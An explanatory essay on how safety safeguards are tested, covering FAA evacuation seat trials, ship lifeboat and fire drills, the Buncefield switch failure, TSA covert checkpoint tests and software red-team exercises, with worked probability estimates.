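Congress ordered the FAA in 2018 to set minimum seat dimensions. Between November 2019 and January 2020, researchers at the agency's medical institute tested whether tighter seating slows an evacuation. They recruited 775 people and timed groups of them leaving a simulated cabin. They measured tightness mainly by seat pitch, the distance from a point on one seat to the same point on the seat in front. The tightest pitch in the evacuation trials was 28 inches, the smallest in airline service. The researchers had also tried 26 inches, but about 8% of participants said they couldn't sit in the seat.

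The FAA researchers expected pitch to make no difference, because people spend more time queuing in the aisle than getting out of their row. The results seemed to support this. In figures reproduced by the National Academies, the average time was 37.1 seconds with a pitch of 32 inches and seats 18 inches wide, and 38.3 seconds with a pitch of 28 inches and seats 16 inches wide. They concluded that current seating should not impede the evacuation of 99% of Americans.

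The National Academies' *Peer Review of the Federal Aviation Administration's Study* (2025), which the medical institute had requested, found that the design and results of the trials did not support the 99% claim. To protect participants, the researchers had excluded anyone under 18, over 60 or with physical limitations. The review's expert committee accepted this reason but thought the researchers could have done more to avoid a group that skewed young even within those limits.

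Its main objection was that the trials never varied what worried Congress, large passengers in small seats. The researchers recruited a broad mix of people, but they could have chosen larger people and varied their number and where they sat. Larger participants did tend to get out more slowly, and a real flight may carry unusually many large passengers.

The trials were also too small to rule out a slowdown of a few seconds. Each of the two arrangements above had only eight runs, and times for the roomier one ranged from 31 to 44 seconds.

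The FAA had already overstated what it knew about cramped seats. In 2018 it told a passenger group that manufacturers had run full demonstrations of the Boeing 737-300 and Airbus A320 with every seat at a 28-inch pitch. The inspector general checked the reports and found that both demonstrations had used larger pitches. Of the 30 demonstration reports that mentioned pitch, only one described a cabin with 28 inches throughout.

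### What the FAA says the test is for

The FAA has never presented the demonstration as a prediction of how a real evacuation would go. In its 2004 rule, it wrote that the test isn't intended to show that everyone can escape "under all conceivable emergency conditions". It told the inspector general that the test has to be repeatable and that smoke might hurt volunteers. It also argued that the auditors had exaggerated the test's importance, since other rules require cabins that burn more slowly, lighting that shows the way out and protection for people in a crash.

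This is a good defence of using the test to compare aircraft. If every manufacturer chose its own realistic emergency, nobody could tell whether a fast time came from a good cabin or an easy emergency. But the FAA also uses the result to decide how many people an aircraft may carry. The inspector general replied that no other standard is meant to show how many passengers can get out safely. For that purpose, it matters a lot that the simulated aircraft took 68 seconds to evacuate with one set of exits and 122 seconds with another set and less obedient passengers.

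In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to study improvements to the evacuation standards by 16 May 2025. Senator Duckworth's office wrote to the agency asking for a copy of the study. In September 2025 the FAA issued a safety alert urging airlines to review how their crews deal with passengers who stop for bags. Islands' *The FAA's Updated Rule For Emergencies Is Targeted To Stop Airline Passengers* reported that the study was still unfinished.

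## Drills and periodic tests on ships

A new type of airliner goes through its evacuation demonstration once, before it carries passengers, but ships need repeated tests because their safeguards can break down while nobody is using them. A lifeboat may hang in salt air for 25 years. If its hook seizes, or a cylinder of firefighting gas slowly leaks until it is empty, there may be no sign of trouble until somebody needs it. Crews look for these hidden failures with periodic tests of equipment that normally lies idle.

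### How often to test

Suppose that a piece of equipment develops hidden failures at a constant rate of λ per year, and that the crew tests it every T years and immediately repairs whatever is wrong. At time t after a test, the probability that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore rises in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average over the interval is half the final value:

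average failure probability = λT/2.

If an emergency is equally likely to come at any time, the probability that a safeguard fails when needed equals the fraction of time it spends with a hidden failure. With 0.02 hidden failures a year and yearly tests, each failure goes undetected for half a year on average, so the probability is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, or 1%.

This assumes a perfect test. Most tests can reveal only some of the possible failures, a share known as the test coverage. Suppose that the coverage is 70% and that the equipment stays in use for 20 years without anyone checking for the other 30%. Those failures build up for 20 years instead of one, so the average failure probability is

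0.7 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 0.007 + 0.06 = 0.067,

or 6.7%. (The straight-line approximation slightly overstates the second term, which is really about 5.8%.) Nearly all of the risk comes from failures that nobody tests for. Testing every month instead of every year would lower the total only to about 6.1%, while a complete overhaul every five years would lower it to 2.2%.

The formula also assumes that testing does no damage. If one test in 50 leaves the equipment disabled until the next test, that alone adds about 2% to the share of time the equipment is out of action, and testing more often doesn't reduce this.

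### Drills and port inspections

Governments first signed the SOLAS convention after the Titanic sank. Its modern version requires every crew member to join an abandon-ship drill and a fire drill at least once a month. Passenger ships hold both every week. In an abandon-ship drill, the crew report to their stations in lifejackets, lower at least one lifeboat and run its engine. Each ordinary lifeboat must go into the water at least once every three months. In a fire drill, the crew start a pump, produce two jets of water, check the firefighters' equipment and operate the fire doors and ventilation controls.

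A fire drill often simulates the fire only by announcing one in, say, the galley. Without heat or smoke, the drill mainly shows whether people know their jobs and whether the equipment runs.

Port inspectors can ask a visiting ship's crew to perform a drill. The Paris MoU, an agreement among 28 mostly European countries, coordinates these inspections, and the Tokyo MOU does the same in the Asia-Pacific region. The two ran a joint campaign on fire safety from September to November 2023. According to Paris MoU's *Report of the 2023 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Fire Safety* (2024), inspectors in its region watched 2,915 fire drills and judged 269 of them, or 9.2%, unsatisfactory. They detained 51 ships because of the drills. Equipment usually had a higher pass rate than the drills. Fire pumps could deliver the required jets on 99.3% of ships, and the ventilation controls for machinery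 spaces were in order on 99.8%.

The number of poor drills that inspectors find depends on how closely they look. During the campaign, they recorded 178 deficiencies in how crews performed fire drills, compared with 84 in the same three months of 2022. Crews' performance presumably didn't worsen that much in a year. Inspectors also recorded no fire drill result in about a quarter of the campaign's inspections, so it is unknown how those crews would have performed.

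Shipowners had known about the campaign well in advance, and the Paris MoU warned that this might have made the results look better. The following July, it held a month of unannounced checks on fire doors. Paris MoU (2024) reported that 13.9% of checks found a problem, up from 9.3% in the announced campaign. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ships were different and inspectors with only one item to check may have been more thorough. But the increase is consistent with some owners repairing their doors when they know that inspectors are coming.

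Fire safety was still the largest category of deficiencies in the Paris region in 2025, at 16.8% of the total, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*. Inspectors there detained 688 ships in 16,474 inspections. In the Tokyo region, 23,230 of 35,546 inspections (65%) found at least one deficiency, according to World Ports' *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*. Deficiencies can include problems with employment contracts as well as fire doors that don't close, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of ships would have failed in an emergency.

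### Deaths in lifeboat drills

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined ten years of accident reports in its *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001). Accidents with lifeboats and their launching equipment killed 12 seafarers and injured 87, all during drills or tests that experienced seafarers were carrying out or supervising. The MAIB put these deaths at 16% of all deaths on merchant ships, but it listed 73 other deaths, so the share was 12 out of 85, or 14%.

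In the same period, the MAIB received no reports of anyone using a lifeboat to escape from a merchant ship. When one ferry's engine room caught fire, the crew prepared the lifeboats, but the captain sent passengers out through a side door onto tugs and rescue boats instead. He couldn't clearly explain his choice, and the investigators suspected he didn't fully trust the lifeboats. Other captains privately told the investigators they felt uneasy about taking part in drills.

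The MAIB asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for SOLAS, to study whether ships still needed lifeboats. Twelve deaths and no rescues are a weak argument for getting rid of lifeboats, which exist for rare disasters that one country may not see in ten years. The MAIB acknowledged that ships under other flags had used theirs. In 1999, for example, everyone got off the cruise ship Sun Vista safely in calm water in the Malacca Strait. The case for making drills safer is much stronger. If crews launch a lifeboat every three months for 25 years, they launch it 100 times for practice and probably never in an emergency, so even a small risk per launch adds up.

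Six of the 12 deaths happened because a hook opened too early. SOLAS requires lifeboats on ships built since July 1986 to have hooks that can open while still carrying the boat's weight. A rotating part called a cam keeps the hook closed. If the crew don't turn the cam all the way back when they recover the boat after a drill, the hook may hold for a while and then open without warning, so one drill can create a hidden failure that kills people in the next. The Nautical Institute's *Oliver Jacob* (2006) describes a crew who had trouble with the release gear's safety device when they reattached their boat. They hoisted it anyway, then decided to launch it again. Both hooks let go, the boat fell 15 metres, and two of the three people aboard died.

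Many accidents happen while crews are recovering the boat, which nobody has to do in a real evacuation:

- In February 2013, a wire broke as the crew of the cruise ship Thomson Majesty hoisted a lifeboat in the Canary Islands, as Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert Issued Following Lifeboat Drill Fatalities* (2013) describes. The boat fell about 20 metres and landed upside down, and five crew members died, Claims Journal (2013) reported.
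- In April 2014, a lifeboat fell from the Nagato Reefer in Southampton while the crew were securing it, injuring one of them. Port inspectors had included the drill in a closer inspection after finding other problems with the ship, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.
- In June 2019, a hook opened as a winch pulled a lifeboat back up to Shell's Auger oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico. The boat fell 80 feet and two people died, according to gCaptain's *US Coast Guard Publishes Report on Fatal Lifeboat Drill Accident*.
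- In March 2025, a crew member of the Beata fell into the water in Riga while securing a lifeboat to its ramp after training, and suffered severe injuries. Latvia's accident investigators describe the case in *Kuģis BEATA*.

Routine checks can also be dangerous. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation M23P0235* (2025) describes an accident during a weekly check on the bulk carrier Golden Zhejiang. An engineer was trying to fix a steering problem when the lifeboat's release mechanism went off unexpectedly. The lifeboat dropped into the water, and a crew member was injured.

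### Making drills safer

After a volunteer was paralysed in an aircraft evacuation demonstration, regulators accepted a less realistic test. Shipping has made similar compromises. The simplest is to lower lifeboats empty. SOLAS once required the operating crew to be aboard when a lifeboat was lowered for its three-monthly launch. Since 2006, they have been allowed to board once it is afloat.

Testing a lifeboat empty protects people if the equipment fails. In November 2025, a lifeboat fell from the cruise ship Carnival Dream in Mexico. The Maritime Executive's *Lifeboat Falls Off Cruise Ship During Safety Drill* (2025) reported that a latch had caught on a cable during a test with nobody on board. After a wrongly assembled winch brake let another lifeboat run down into the water with two people inside, the MAIB recommended in *Failure of lifeboat winch brake on research vessel Marine Explorer*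 that the ship's owners generally keep people out of lifeboats during maintenance and other non-emergency work.

A lifeboat carrying 150 people who weigh 75 kg each is over 11 tonnes heavier than an empty one, so launching it empty doesn't show whether the wires, hooks and brake can take the full weight. The crew also get no practice at boarding beside the deck or controlling the descent from inside. SOLAS partly makes up for this by requiring a test of the winch brake every five years with 1.1 times the weight of the fully loaded boat. Testers can use bags of water instead of people.

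Some ships carry free-fall lifeboats, which slide off a ramp and drop into the sea. Their crews can practise with a simulated launch, strapping themselves in and operating the release while restraints stop the boat from sliding more than a short distance. This doesn't test how the boat enters the water or whether the seats protect people from the impact. In one case in the MAIB's review, a seat failed during a real free-fall launch and injured someone. A simulated launch probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with the seat.

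The equipment that holds a lifeboat during a drill also has to be strong enough. In 2020, wire slings holding a free-fall lifeboat on the bulk carrier Blue Bosporus broke during a drill near Vancouver. The boat fell about 14 metres, seriously injuring two people, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M20P0353*.

Fall-prevention devices protect against lifeboat hooks that open too early. A strap can hold the boat if a hook opens, or a pin can lock the hook closed. The crew have to remove the device before they can release the boat, which is an extra step to remember in an emergency. A locking pin can also hide a badly reset hook, because the pin keeps the hook closed during the drill even if the cam is in the wrong place.

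SOLAS also required shipowners to check older hooks against a stricter standard and to replace or modify those that failed by July 2019. This does not make drills less realistic, because it changes the lifeboat instead of the drill. However, it does not address broken wires, so it would not have saved the crew of the Thomson Majesty.

### Safeguards that nobody can fully test

Many ships use carbon dioxide to put out engine room fires. The crew get everyone out, close the vents and release the gas from a bank of cylinders, which lowers the oxygen level until the fire goes out. At that concentration the gas would kill anyone still inside. A full discharge also empties the cylinders, so the ship has no protection until somebody refills them.

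Crews and service companies therefore test the parts separately. They weigh the cylinders or measure the level of liquid inside, blow air through the pipes, sound the alarms and try the release controls with the gas disconnected. These checks are useful but can miss a valve that sticks only under full pressure or a pipe joint that gives way when the gas rushes through. International rules require 85% of the gas to reach the engine room within two minutes, and blowing air through the pipes doesn't show whether the system can meet that requirement.

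Even if all the gas arrives, it can leak out. In the 2023 campaign, inspectors found on 3.8% of ships ventilation openings that crews couldn't close. A drill also can't fully recreate the decision to release the gas when somebody may be missing.

Shipowners could learn more by discharging the systems on ships that are about to be scrapped. But by the rule of three, a failure rate as high as 10% would still be plausible after 30 discharges without a failure, and newer systems might perform differently.

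Inflatable liferafts are also hard to test because specialists have to repack them after use. Crews don't often inflate them, so they have fewer opportunities to get hurt or to discover faults. The MAIB gave this as one reason it had fewer reports of accidents with liferafts than with lifeboats.

### Assembling passengers at sea

Nobody can safely rehearse abandoning a full cruise ship in a storm, so designers use computer models to estimate how long it would take. The estimates depend on how quickly passengers respond to an alarm. In *Fire Safety Engineering Group (FSEG) evacuation research*, the University of Greenwich describes how its researchers measured response times in "semi-unannounced" drills on ships at sea. Passengers knew there would be a drill during the voyage, but not when.

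The researchers found that the response times in the IMO's guidelines were wrong, so designers who followed them could misjudge how well a ship would evacuate. The IMO accepted the new data in 2007 and revised the guidelines.

The European SAFEGUARD project followed with more trials on ferries and a cruise ship. About 2,500 passengers took part on the cruise ship. They wore tags that picked up infrared signals from beacons around the ship, from which researchers worked out where people started and when they reached their assembly stations. The team simulated the same drills and compared the predicted arrival times with the real ones. FSEG, the Greenwich group, published the data and a suggested procedure for checking other ship evacuation models. In 2012, the project also recommended changes to the IMO guidelines, including additional scenarios.

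Comparing a model with a real drill is a much better check than comparing it with another model. But the trials stopped at the assembly stations, before anyone boarded a lifeboat, and took place without smoke or a sinking ship. A model could match every arrival time and still be badly wrong about how people move when the deck is tilting. The Greenwich group studied movement on sloping decks separately, using a large simulator in Canada. Passengers expecting a drill may also respond differently from those who think the ship could be on fire, and it is hard to know which group would be faster.

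### Buncefield

On the morning of 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour spread and exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. The tank had a safety switch to prevent overflows, which the depot's contractor tested periodically.

*Buncefield*, a report by Britain's regulators of major industrial hazards, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes how the safeguards on a fuel tank failed. Staff normally monitored the fuel level on a gauge, which also had alarms. If the fuel rose too far, an independent switch was supposed to sound another alarm and shut off the supply. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., and the switch didn't work either. By 5:37 petrol was coming out of vents in the tank's roof, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time it exploded just after six.

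The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm just as rising fuel would have, and the tester then had to return it to horizontal. The manufacturer had also designed the switch to detect low fuel levels, and when it was set up that way, the tester pushed the lever down instead. On a tank that needed protection from overfilling, the lower position disabled the switch.

A padlock should have held the lever in place between tests. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and they didn't fit it. After tests, they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The switch could therefore pass every test and be useless until the next one. Testing it more often wouldn't have helped. Someone needed to check that the lever was secure before leaving, or record its position before touching it, as the researchers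 who tested household smoke alarms did with the alarms' condition.

The depot had more obvious problems too. The control screen showed an emergency stop button that nobody had connected. Some supervisors didn't know this, and the contractor had never tested the button. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months, and staff often just moved it up and down to free it.

Finding a fault didn't always lead to a quick repair. Staff knew in early April 2004 that the tank's previous safety switch wasn't working, but kept using the tank until a new switch went in on 1 July. For equipment with 0.02 hidden failures a year, a three-month delay before each repair adds 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 percentage points, to the average failure probability. That is half the 1% that remains with perfect yearly tests.

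Independent auditors who visited the depot had checked whether safety systems were in place, but not whether they worked. After the explosion, the switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

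## Undercover tests at airport checkpoints

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to take a fake bomb or a disabled gun through airport security. The screeners are not supposed to know about the test until afterwards, because they may work harder if they know they are being tested.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at about 440 US airports, has run such tests since 2002. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, runs separate tests. The results are mostly secret, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published much about the methods.

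### How a covert test works

Testers start with a scenario, which specifies the fake weapon and the part of the screening system it has to get past. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how two TSA offices chose their scenarios. The Inspection office, which looks for weaknesses of any kind, used current intelligence about terrorists and tested only attacks that would kill people if they were real. Security Operations, which checks whether screeners follow procedures, relied mainly on its staff's judgement about what screeners tend to get wrong.

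Security Operations did not consult the TSA's risk assessment, which in 2016 included 20 attack scenarios involving the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers. Only one of the 30 scenarios Security Operations planned for the following year used such a lane.

A fake weapon has to resemble the real one in the ways that the equipment and the screeners would detect. If a fake bomb lacks the properties that a scanner measures, the scanner is working correctly when it doesn't flag the fake, and testers learn nothing about whether it would detect a real bomb. TSA testers have worked with a government laboratory to make their fakes.

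For safety, someone at the airport has to know about an undercover test in advance. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) reports that testers typically told the airport police half an hour before a test and the local TSA director five minutes before, with instructions not to tell the screeners. The Inspection office later began testing several checkpoints at the same time and leaving after the first round, because it had no reliable way to stop word of a test from spreading.

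If a screener finds the item, the tester reveals who they are and records a pass. If the tester reaches the departure area with it, the result is a failure. Testers then go over the result with the screeners, and any screener who failed must retrain before doing that task again.

In the programme GAO reviewed in 2008, testers invalidated a test if they decided the equipment had failed to respond. Suppose that screeners catch the item in 60 of 100 tests, miss it in 30, and have no chance to catch it in the other 10 because a detector stays silent. Excluding those 10 raises the detection rate from 60% to 67%, but a real attacker would benefit as much from a silent detector as from a careless screener. TSA officials justified the exclusion by saying that the fake item might have been badly made. They could have checked this by trying the same fake on a detector known to work, which is called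 a positive control.

### What 67 failures in 70 tests means

In June 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from undercover tests by the DHS inspector general (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Testers got fake explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an alarm went off, but the pat-down that followed still missed the fake bomb. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020), the tests took place in April and May and used disabled handguns and simulated explosives carried on the body.

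The failure rate was 96%. If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence range would be about 88% to 99%, so bad luck can't explain the result. That November, the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the tests took place at eight airports, not the "dozens" in the ABC story, and that the results were consistent at all of them (Roth 2015, *TSA*).

How worrying this is depends partly on how skilled the testers were. Roth said that the 2015 testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training", whereas two years earlier the head of the TSA had described the agency's own red team as "super terrorists" who knew exactly how screening worked. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported Roth as saying that the TSA's internal tests had shown similar results, so the agency shouldn't have been surprised.

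Even so, the result does not mean that screeners miss 96% of the weapons people bring to airports. Many people who bring a gun have presumably just forgotten that it is in their bag. Suppose that 98% of guns arrive this way and screeners miss 10% of them, while owners hide the other 2% as well as the auditors did. The share missed is then

0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.96 = 0.117,

or about 12%. The 98% and 10% are invented. Counting confiscated guns wouldn't supply the real miss rate, because the count leaves out every gun that got through.

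The 96% figure is more relevant to somebody planning an attack, but it isn't the chance that an attack would succeed. An attacker also has to obtain a working weapon, avoid the intelligence services and use the weapon on board. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks reinforced cockpit doors and passengers willing to fight back have done the most for aircraft security since 2001. The tests measured only how well checkpoints stopped people carrying hidden items, so Roth went too far in calling them an accurate reflection of "the totality of aviation security".

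The absence of another September 11 can't show how well checkpoints work, because nobody knows how many attackers have tried to get through them or been deterred by them.

The DHS Office of Inspector General tested checkpoints again in 2017. *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness*, a one-page public summary, reports weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but gives no failure rate. A source indicated to ABC News that the rate was around 80%. Without knowing whether the scenarios were equally hard in both years, we can't conclude that screening had improved since 2015.

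### Local tests that were too easy

TSA staff at each airport also tested their own screeners. In 2007 the agency redesigned these local tests to measure performance nationally, beginning with 1,600 tests in each of three groups of airports. In 2015 a contractor repeated the local tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse. The TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably been too favourable.

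One reason was that screeners recognised the testers. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* quotes GAO's finding that officials at seven of ten airports had trouble finding people screeners wouldn't recognise to play passengers. It adds that testers who sympathise with the screeners may give themselves away unintentionally. According to Defense Daily, TSA officials also deliberately warned airports about the inspector general's covert tests of airport access in 2006, telling them the methods and describing one of the testers.

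The TSA relaunched the local tests in 2016 and sent teams from headquarters to run the same scenarios as a check on the local results. GAO compared the two sets of results over three six-month periods. In every period, screeners at checkpoints detected fewer items when the headquarters teams ran the tests, and the gap was larger than the TSA considered acceptable. The size of each gap is secret.

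GAO also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test it watched but failed many headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

Differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap, since about 80 local teams assembled their own fakes and bags, using some parts they had bought themselves. But in tests of checked baggage, the local and headquarters results were close enough to meet the TSA's standard. This fits the idea that screeners were recognising people, because those who check suitcases behind the scenes don't see the passengers.

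The TSA had meanwhile been sending the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of screeners' performance. It stopped using headquarters tests as a check in December 2018. GAO's follow-up to *Aviation Security* reports that the TSA then judged both sets of results too unreliable for national analysis. In March 2020 the TSA introduced a replacement called Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for certain items over time at selected airports.

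### People miss what they seldom see

Real bombs are extremely rare, which is a problem for even a perfectly secret test. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up looking sooner when tools were rare.

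Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" button. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the option to correct helped much less with more realistic images of X-rayed bags.

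Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained TSA screeners, like amateurs, miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

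In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so misses go up and false alarms go down. Their ability to tell a weapon from a harmless object doesn't get worse. Reversing this shift would increase false alarms. The TSA was screening about 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015, so if each had one bag, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point would mean another 18,000 bag searches a day. Several attempts to correct the shift failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped.

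Airports can use threat image projection to make threats seem more common. While a screener uses an X-ray machine, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's real bag, or shows an image of an entirely fake bag. When the screener presses a button to report the threat, or misses it, the machine reveals that it was fake. Each inserted picture is a small challenge test that also gives the screener practice.

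This allows far more tests than sending people through checkpoints. GAO analysed about 12,000 of the TSA's covert tests from the 2017 fiscal year. The TSA screened about 804 million passengers the following year, so there was roughly one test for every 67,000 passengers. Making fake weapons as common as the rarest tools in Wolfe's experiment would take about 8 million undercover passengers a year. Covert tests at close to this rate therefore hardly change how often screeners see a weapon, though a rumour that testers are in the building could still make screeners more alert for a day.

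Inserted pictures of weapons change how screeners perform, and the scores describe screeners who are used to seeing them. This isn't a problem while the system stays on, because a real weapon would appear among the same fake ones. If an airport turned the system off, its screeners might miss more weapons, and the old scores would then overstate their performance. The scores also measure only how well screeners read X-ray images, not whether they would find the weapon when searching the bag or whether a pat-down would find one under a passenger's clothes.

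HSToday quotes a 2016 GAO finding that airports' reports on assessments of X-ray operators were incomplete every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software.

### Measuring performance or hunting for weaknesses

TSA inspectors carried out more than 20,000 covert tests between September 2002 and June 2007. GAO said that the results could not be used to measure performance, even at a single airport, because the inspectors had not chosen times and checkpoints at random. The tests could still reveal weaknesses, since one successful attempt shows that a method can work.

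GAO had earlier argued that the TSA should set performance measures for these tests, while accepting that screeners might never catch everything. TSA officials disagreed. They did not want airports to score 100%, because this would suggest that the tests were too easy to reveal weaknesses. For the local tests that began in 2007, they planned to set performance measures only for the easier scenarios.

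The TSA was right to keep the hard tests separate. Suppose a red team finds a method that beats screeners nine times out of ten. The agency fixes the weakness, but the next year the team finds another method that works equally well. The reported failure rate is 90% in both years, even though the checkpoint has improved.

Repeating the same tests every year avoids this problem but makes improvements hard to interpret. If screeners go from catching 60% of ten familiar fakes to catching 95%, they may have become better at finding weapons or just learned to recognise those ten. Companies that send their employees fake phishing emails face the same difficulty.

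The two purposes also require different testers. Those measuring performance should follow a script and have no stake in the result, while those looking for weaknesses should improvise and want to get past the screeners. TSA staff at the airport ran the local tests, and they had reasons to want the screeners to do well. The local results went to the White House budget office, and from 2018 the TSA also judged airport directors partly on how closely these results matched those from headquarters.

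Testers can first look for a method that can get items past screeners, then repeat it at randomly chosen airports to measure how often it works. The Inspection office moved toward this approach in 2016, when it began selecting airports at random and recruited statisticians to help design its tests. It ran one scenario 280 times at larger airports. If those tests were independent and screeners caught half of the items, the estimated detection rate for that scenario would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

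### From finding a weakness to fixing it

Between 2003 and 2007, TSA inspectors made 43 recommendations based on covert tests, and the office in charge of screening acted on 25. For the other 18, it either did nothing or took steps whose relevance was unclear to the Government Accountability Office. Nobody ran follow-up tests to find out whether the changes had worked.

In 2015 the TSA set up a formal process for dealing with security weaknesses. Its inspectors submitted nine, three of them directly related to screening passengers and bags. By September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them. The TSA had closed one after two years because the responsible office had separately changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of those had waited four to seven months for someone to take charge of them.

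When GAO updated *Aviation Security* (2019) for Congress that June, the process still had not resolved any of the nine, although the TSA had added deadlines for important steps. This appears to be the last public count, so it is unclear how many remain open.

The TSA made temporary changes in some of the cases that were still open. It also revised its training in response to 56 of the 62 risks it reviewed for possible training changes between May 2015 and June 2019. In early 2016, it used covert test results to design a new way of screening carry-on bags, in which passengers take out larger electronic devices so that the X-ray image is clearer. Screeners detected more threats in a trial of the procedure, and the TSA adopted it nationwide. However, Roth told Congress that tests in 2014 had found no improvement in checked baggage screening since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment.

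CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had let only 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, see a key finding from the inspector general's latest checkpoint tests. The audit, issued in November 2025, questioned whether the scanners could detect enough to support a change in screening rules that year. According to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*, the inspector general had first alerted the office of Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, in August 2025.

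Noem told Congress that the department had carried out all the audit's recommendations. The inspector general wrote in March that he had received no evidence of this, and the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved". In 2015, by contrast, the Secretary had called in the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of getting the preliminary results and ordered a plan to fix the problems.

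## Simulated attacks and planted faults in software

Like airport screeners, people who defend computer networks look for a rare attacker among a huge amount of harmless traffic. But network safeguards are often cheaper to test. A program can replay an attack every night, and engineers can switch off a server to see whether its backup works, without the physical danger of a lifeboat drill.

### Four methods

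Testers of software safeguards mainly use four methods, which differ in what they stage.

| Method | What testers stage | Do the defenders know? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Attempts to break into an agreed system | Usually | A list of weaknesses and how serious they are |
| Red-team exercise | A whole attack with a particular goal | Only a few managers | Whether the team reached the goal, and when anyone noticed |
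| Automated attack simulation | Known attack techniques, replayed by a program | Usually | The share of techniques blocked or detected |
| Fault injection | The breakdown of a component, with no attacker | Usually | Whether the backup took over and users were unaffected |

A penetration test might examine a bank's payment website for two weeks. The bank may give the testers passwords and documents to save time, because the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for security tests at financial firms, describes such tests as detailed and useful. But it adds that they often cover one system in isolation, so they don't show how a whole organisation would cope with a targeted attack.

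A red team needs only one route to its goal and has little reason to investigate other weaknesses it passes along the way, so its report is a poor inventory of what needs fixing. The report is much better evidence of whether anyone would notice an intruder. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, describes its red-team tests in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* as a way to assess how well an organisation detects and responds to attacks.

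CISA's tests have two phases, according to OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure*. The team first tries to avoid notice, then tries to provoke a response. The second phase helps explain a failure to detect the first, which might only mean that the intruder was unusually good. Defenders who also miss an intruder trying to attract attention have a serious problem. This happened in a 2022 test of a large organisation with sites across the US. The American Hospital Association's *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening* quotes CISA as saying that the organisation had mature security but detected nothing in either phase.

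Automated simulations usually draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. They work well as periodic tests. If an update silently disables a particular alarm once every five years on average, the formula used for ships' equipment shows that the alarm would be out of action about 10% of the time with a yearly test and about 0.03% of the time with a daily test.

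The US military ran one of the best-known early red-team exercises, Eligible Receiver 97, in June 1997. A team from the National Security Agency played hackers working for a hostile government. Using publicly available tools, it got into military networks, including those of US Pacific Command. The attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines were only hypothetical. In February 1998, real intruders broke into military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq until investigators traced the intrusions to teenagers. The Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks in December 1998, 18 months after the exercise had shown they were vulnerable.

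### Staged attacks on European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to undergo a staged attack at least every three years. These attacks, known in the law as threat-led penetration testing, are red-team exercises in the sense used here. The requirement covers payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year and the largest banks, among others, but the authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test. The European Central Bank oversees the tests at the banks it classes as significant, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

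The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks were already using. They updated it to match the new law (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025).

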